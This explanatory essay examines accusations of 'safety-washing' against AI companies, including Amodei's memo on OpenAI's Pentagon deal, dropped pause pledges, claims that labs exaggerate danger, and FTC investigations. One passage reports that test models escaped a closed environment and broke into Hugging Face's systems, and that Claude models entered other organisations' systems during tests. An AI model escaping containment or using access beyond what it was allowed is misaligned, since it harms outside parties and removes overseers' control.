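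Searches covering 2023 to December 2026 found no other use of the term by an established news outlet, an AI company or a company's leader, and no evidence that one AI laboratory has used it against another. The searches may well have missed a few uses, but the term is probably rare in the press.

One likely reason is that journalists tend to report an accusation in the accuser's words, and people angry with an AI company can choose blunter ones. "Safety theater" also resembles the familiar "security theater", a phrase the security expert Bruce Schneier popularised for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. The use of such phrases shows that the complaint is common, but not that the word "safety-washing" has spread.

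### Amodei's memo about OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-documented accusation by one leading laboratory against another. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Anthropic's model Claude and labelling the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

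Amodei wrote to Anthropic's employees about that agreement on 27 February. The Information, which obtained the memo, reported in its broadcast *Anthropic CEO Memo* (2026) on 4 March that he had called the deal "safety theater". Fortune (2026) confirmed the phrase and reported that he also called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious". Another Fortune report (2026) quoted him describing public statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as "straight up lies". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* gives the fuller phrase "80% safety theater".

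This is very close to a charge of safety-washing, since Amodei said most of the deal's protections were for show. He also alleged intent, because a lie is deliberate. To check the charge, an outsider would need to read the contract to see which uses it ruled out and who would decide whether the Pentagon had broken the rules. OpenAI hastily updated the contract after the criticism. That suggests the first version had weaknesses, though OpenAI may simply have wanted to end the bad publicity.

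Anthropic had just lost government business while a competitor gained it, so Amodei had an obvious commercial reason to disparage the deal. Still, a memo to colleagues is usually better evidence of what an executive believes than a press release, but this one went to more than 2,000 people, and Amodei must have known it could leak.

Some people who had sympathised with Anthropic in the dispute thought the memo was unfair, and pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits on military use. Investors were also urging calm. On 5 March, Amodei apologised "for the tone" of the memo.

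### Promises that outsiders can check

Accusations are easier to support when a company has promised something measurable. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give 20% of the computing resources it then had to its new Superalignment team, which Dobbe criticised. Fortune (2024) reported the following May that the team never received those resources, citing half a dozen sources familiar with its work. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, and several of its members had resigned.

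If the sources are right, the team received less than the 20% OpenAI had promised, and readers can recognize that shortfall without deciding whether the team was studying the right danger. The promise had also made OpenAI look serious about safety, so this would be one of the clearest cases of safety-washing under any definition that leaves out intent. It is less clear under a definition that requires deception, because OpenAI may have meant to keep the promise when it made it.

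The same month, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments at a government summit in Seoul. They promised, among other things, not to develop or deploy AI systems if they could not sufficiently reduce the risks. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Jamie Moles of the cybersecurity company ExtraHop was unimpressed, and mentioned the disbanded OpenAI team and said "they're saying one thing and doing the other". Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for a public say in technology, described self-regulation as "a classic play by powerful industries" to hold off effective laws.

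Cantwell-Corn wanted mandatory rules, but Moles didn't trust politicians to regulate long-term problems and preferred company leaders to state publicly what they would do. Moles also suggested testing a voluntary promise by asking the company for concrete examples of when it has slowed down. A company that has never delayed anything may never have needed to, but it can't offer much evidence that its promise has any effect.

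In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating international safety pledges. TIME reported that their open letter objected to the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's most capable models, without accompanying details of its safety testing. PauseAI UK, an activist group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, released the letter. Anyone can check whether a company published test details at launch, but a company can test a model without publishing the results, so the letter is better evidence of a broken promise about openness than of an unsafe product.

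Safeguards inside the companies are harder to check. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reported that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who had written a paper with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A company could then truthfully advertise the protections on its public chatbot and still give people a false impression of how carefully it handles the same technology internally.

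This gap has already had consequences. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for the test. Anthropic then found that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems during its own tests. It said its standard safeguards would have blocked this, which is a fair defence of its public products but not of the tests.

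### Weakened pledges to pause

On 7 July 2026, the Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported the results of a safety index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

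When a company openly drops a pledge, any safety-washing happened earlier, while the company had a reputation for caution based on a promise it would not keep once doing so became expensive. Whether that reputation was undeserved depends on whether the promise looked firmer than it was.

Anthropic is the most instructive case because its reputation depends heavily on safety. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment in its responsible scaling policy to pause if the required protections were not ready in time. Under the revised policy, it will delay when necessary "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". When competitors are close, that condition might rarely require a delay.

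*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, sets out the company's reasons. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. It turned some of its former requirements, including a demanding security standard, into recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protections it already had.

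In the earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had reserved the right to revise it and warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. Still, readers could easily have thought that the company had bound itself. If Anthropic benefited from that impression and did little to correct it, critics have a reasonable case, even though the exception was public.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Khlaaf thought the company had focused on distant catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected ordinary harms, such as chatbot errors. By this account, the new policy is no worse than the old one, and Anthropic is at least being more candid.

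#### The reviewers' interests and Mistral's reply

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute has long wanted tougher action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. Those views could have affected the grades, which depend on the reviewers' judgement, more than the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old and new policies.

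Mistral, a French company, replied that the index penalises open-source developers. It publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so its customers can adapt the models and add whatever safety controls they need. It also said that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe. Mistral has a commercial interest in this argument, and it was one of four companies that did not answer the institute's survey. But the argument has some merit, because grades based largely on companies' policies could miss precautions that customers take.

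### Companies accused of exaggerating danger

VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, reported a very different accusation on 28 September 2026. Uljan Sharka, the founder and chief executive of Domyn, which the EU had chosen to build an advanced open-source model, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of making AI sound more dangerous than it is. Despite the headline, he was not saying that their products are less safe than the companies claim.

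Sharka says that AI has stopped improving, and that the laboratories train their models to behave in frightening ways and then present the behaviour as autonomous. He says the warnings are meant to raise the companies' valuations before they sell shares to the public, and to bring about a delay that would give them time to build AI that lives up to the hype. When asked whether he was comfortable seeing the word "lying" in print, Sharka said it was the truth for him.

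Sharka relied on his years of experience building AI systems, which he described as "digital books" that do what people tell them to. OpenAI and Anthropic answered that their fears are real and come from private tests and from models Sharka has never seen. Outsiders can't easily check that reply, but the break-ins of July 2026 are better evidence for those fears and contradict Sharka's description. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown security flaw, and the company later concluded that the episode was part of a wider pattern of models using misaligned strategies to complete hard tasks. The claim that AI has stopped improving is also wrong, since models became much more capable during 2026.

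Domyn competes with both companies by selling AI systems that its customers fully own and control. Customers would have less reason to pay for an American model if they believed Sharka.

#### How this differs from safety-washing

A company that exaggerates danger gives a false impression, but not one of safety. The potential harms also differ. People who believe a company's overstated claims of safety may buy a dangerous product or oppose a law that would have protected them. Exaggerated danger may lead people to support laws they don't need, or to pay too much for the company's shares because they think its technology is more powerful than it is.

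The charges can overlap, because a company that warns the public about danger may look more responsible than one that says nothing. If it doesn't believe its warnings, or doesn't act on them, it could be giving a false impression of commitment to safety. That would count as safety-washing even though the company was describing its product as dangerous.

#### Regulation and open models

Other critics think the warnings are meant to get the government to restrict competitors. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) quotes the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI were in "panic mode" as Chinese firms offered similar models at a fraction of the cost. McNamee thought the two companies were trying to get the government to ban competing open-source products "in the interest of safety".

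More of the evidence for this concerns Anthropic than OpenAI. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after their absence had become news, and Anthropic did not sign. Masnick complained in a 29 July post, under the *ai safety* heading of the technology blog Techdirt, that Anthropic said it opposed a ban on such models but wanted to ban everything that makes them good. Anthropic had never released an open-weight model, so restrictions on them would mainly affect other companies.

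A company that sincerely considered open-weight models dangerous might take the same position, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to examine its proposals carefully, but it doesn't show that the proposals are wrong or the company insincere. Nvidia also had an interest in the letter, since it sells chips to people who run open models.

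*The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), an article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes a related criticism. It argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and put it in fewer hands. If so, the warnings could do harm even if everyone who gives them is honest. *Reason* generally prefers free markets, so it is likely to oppose restrictions of this kind whatever their purpose.

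#### Alexander's rebuttal

Alexander (2026), a blogger who has long written about existential risk, replied to these theories on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He divided them by the companies' supposed motive for exaggerating danger: to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to persuade governments that only a few large firms can be trusted with AI. He called all of these theories "clearly false".

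One of his arguments is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. The survey predates the most recent warnings.

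Alexander also pointed out that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. This is good evidence against the theory that they invented the danger to sell products or shares. He added that such a plot would be very stupid. Altman's decision on 11 September to call off OpenAI's share sale for the year, which he attributed to concerns about AI safety, fits that point.

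But Alexander's evidence doesn't rule out a more modest accusation. An executive can sincerely fear AI and still choose which dangers to publicise, or favour rules that suit the company. To support that charge, a critic would have to examine particular warnings and proposals, as Masnick did.

### Warnings without restraint

In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, published on 18 September 2026, the journalist Legum mainly complains that companies are not acting on their warnings. This complaint belongs with the accusations of overstating a commitment to safety. The title suggests that the danger is exaggerated, and McNamee argues something like that in the article.

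A few days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. It came shortly after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, had resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI models might be capable of "taking over the entire internet". Legum called his remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development. Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed Amodei's call. Legum noted that Musk's company SpaceX sells computing capacity to Anthropic and competes with it, so Musk had commercial reasons both to support Anthropic and to want it to slow down.

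A company that warns about the danger of its models but doesn't slow down may be failing to act on a real danger, or it may have exaggerated the danger and be carrying on reasonably. Legum's evidence is consistent with both accusations, so a reader also needs evidence about how dangerous the models are to decide between them.

Amodei could answer that one company would achieve little by stopping alone, which is why he asked for industry-wide standards and limits. This position is coherent, but it allows every company to keep going while it waits for the others. It would be more convincing if Anthropic took whatever steps it could on its own.

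Anthropic did take one of these steps within a month. Amodei had proposed that companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Legum had found it unclear what this would mean in practice. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) describes an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October with the evaluator METR. Six METR staff received access to Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove material, but only in categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

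This answers part of Legum's complaint and part of the forum criticism that evaluators depend on companies for access and can't speak freely. But Anthropic still decides what falls into the categories, and outside access doesn't slow development by itself. Legum writes the newsletter Oligarch Watch, which follows Musk closely, so he has a political and commercial interest in stories about powerful technology executives.

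### Consumer-protection cases

In 2026, American authorities began to examine whether AI companies' claims about safety had misled customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and the New York Post reported that it was drafting orders, similar to subpoenas, that can compel companies to hand over documents and executives to testify. Brinsa, a consultant, explains that a statement or omission is deceptive under the FTC Act if it is important to a customer's decision and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a sales presentation promised that AI agents run in "contained" environments, for example, investigators could compare the promise with the company's own incident records. Like ESMA's approach to greenwashing, the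 FTC Act's test for deception does not require proof of intent. Neely reports that eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, alleging that it deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. Most state attorneys general are elected and can gain politically from such a case, and their allegations are untested in court. Even if the cases succeed, they will cover only part of what critics call safety-washing, because a company can mislead researchers, governments or its own staff about its commitment to safety without deceiving a customer.
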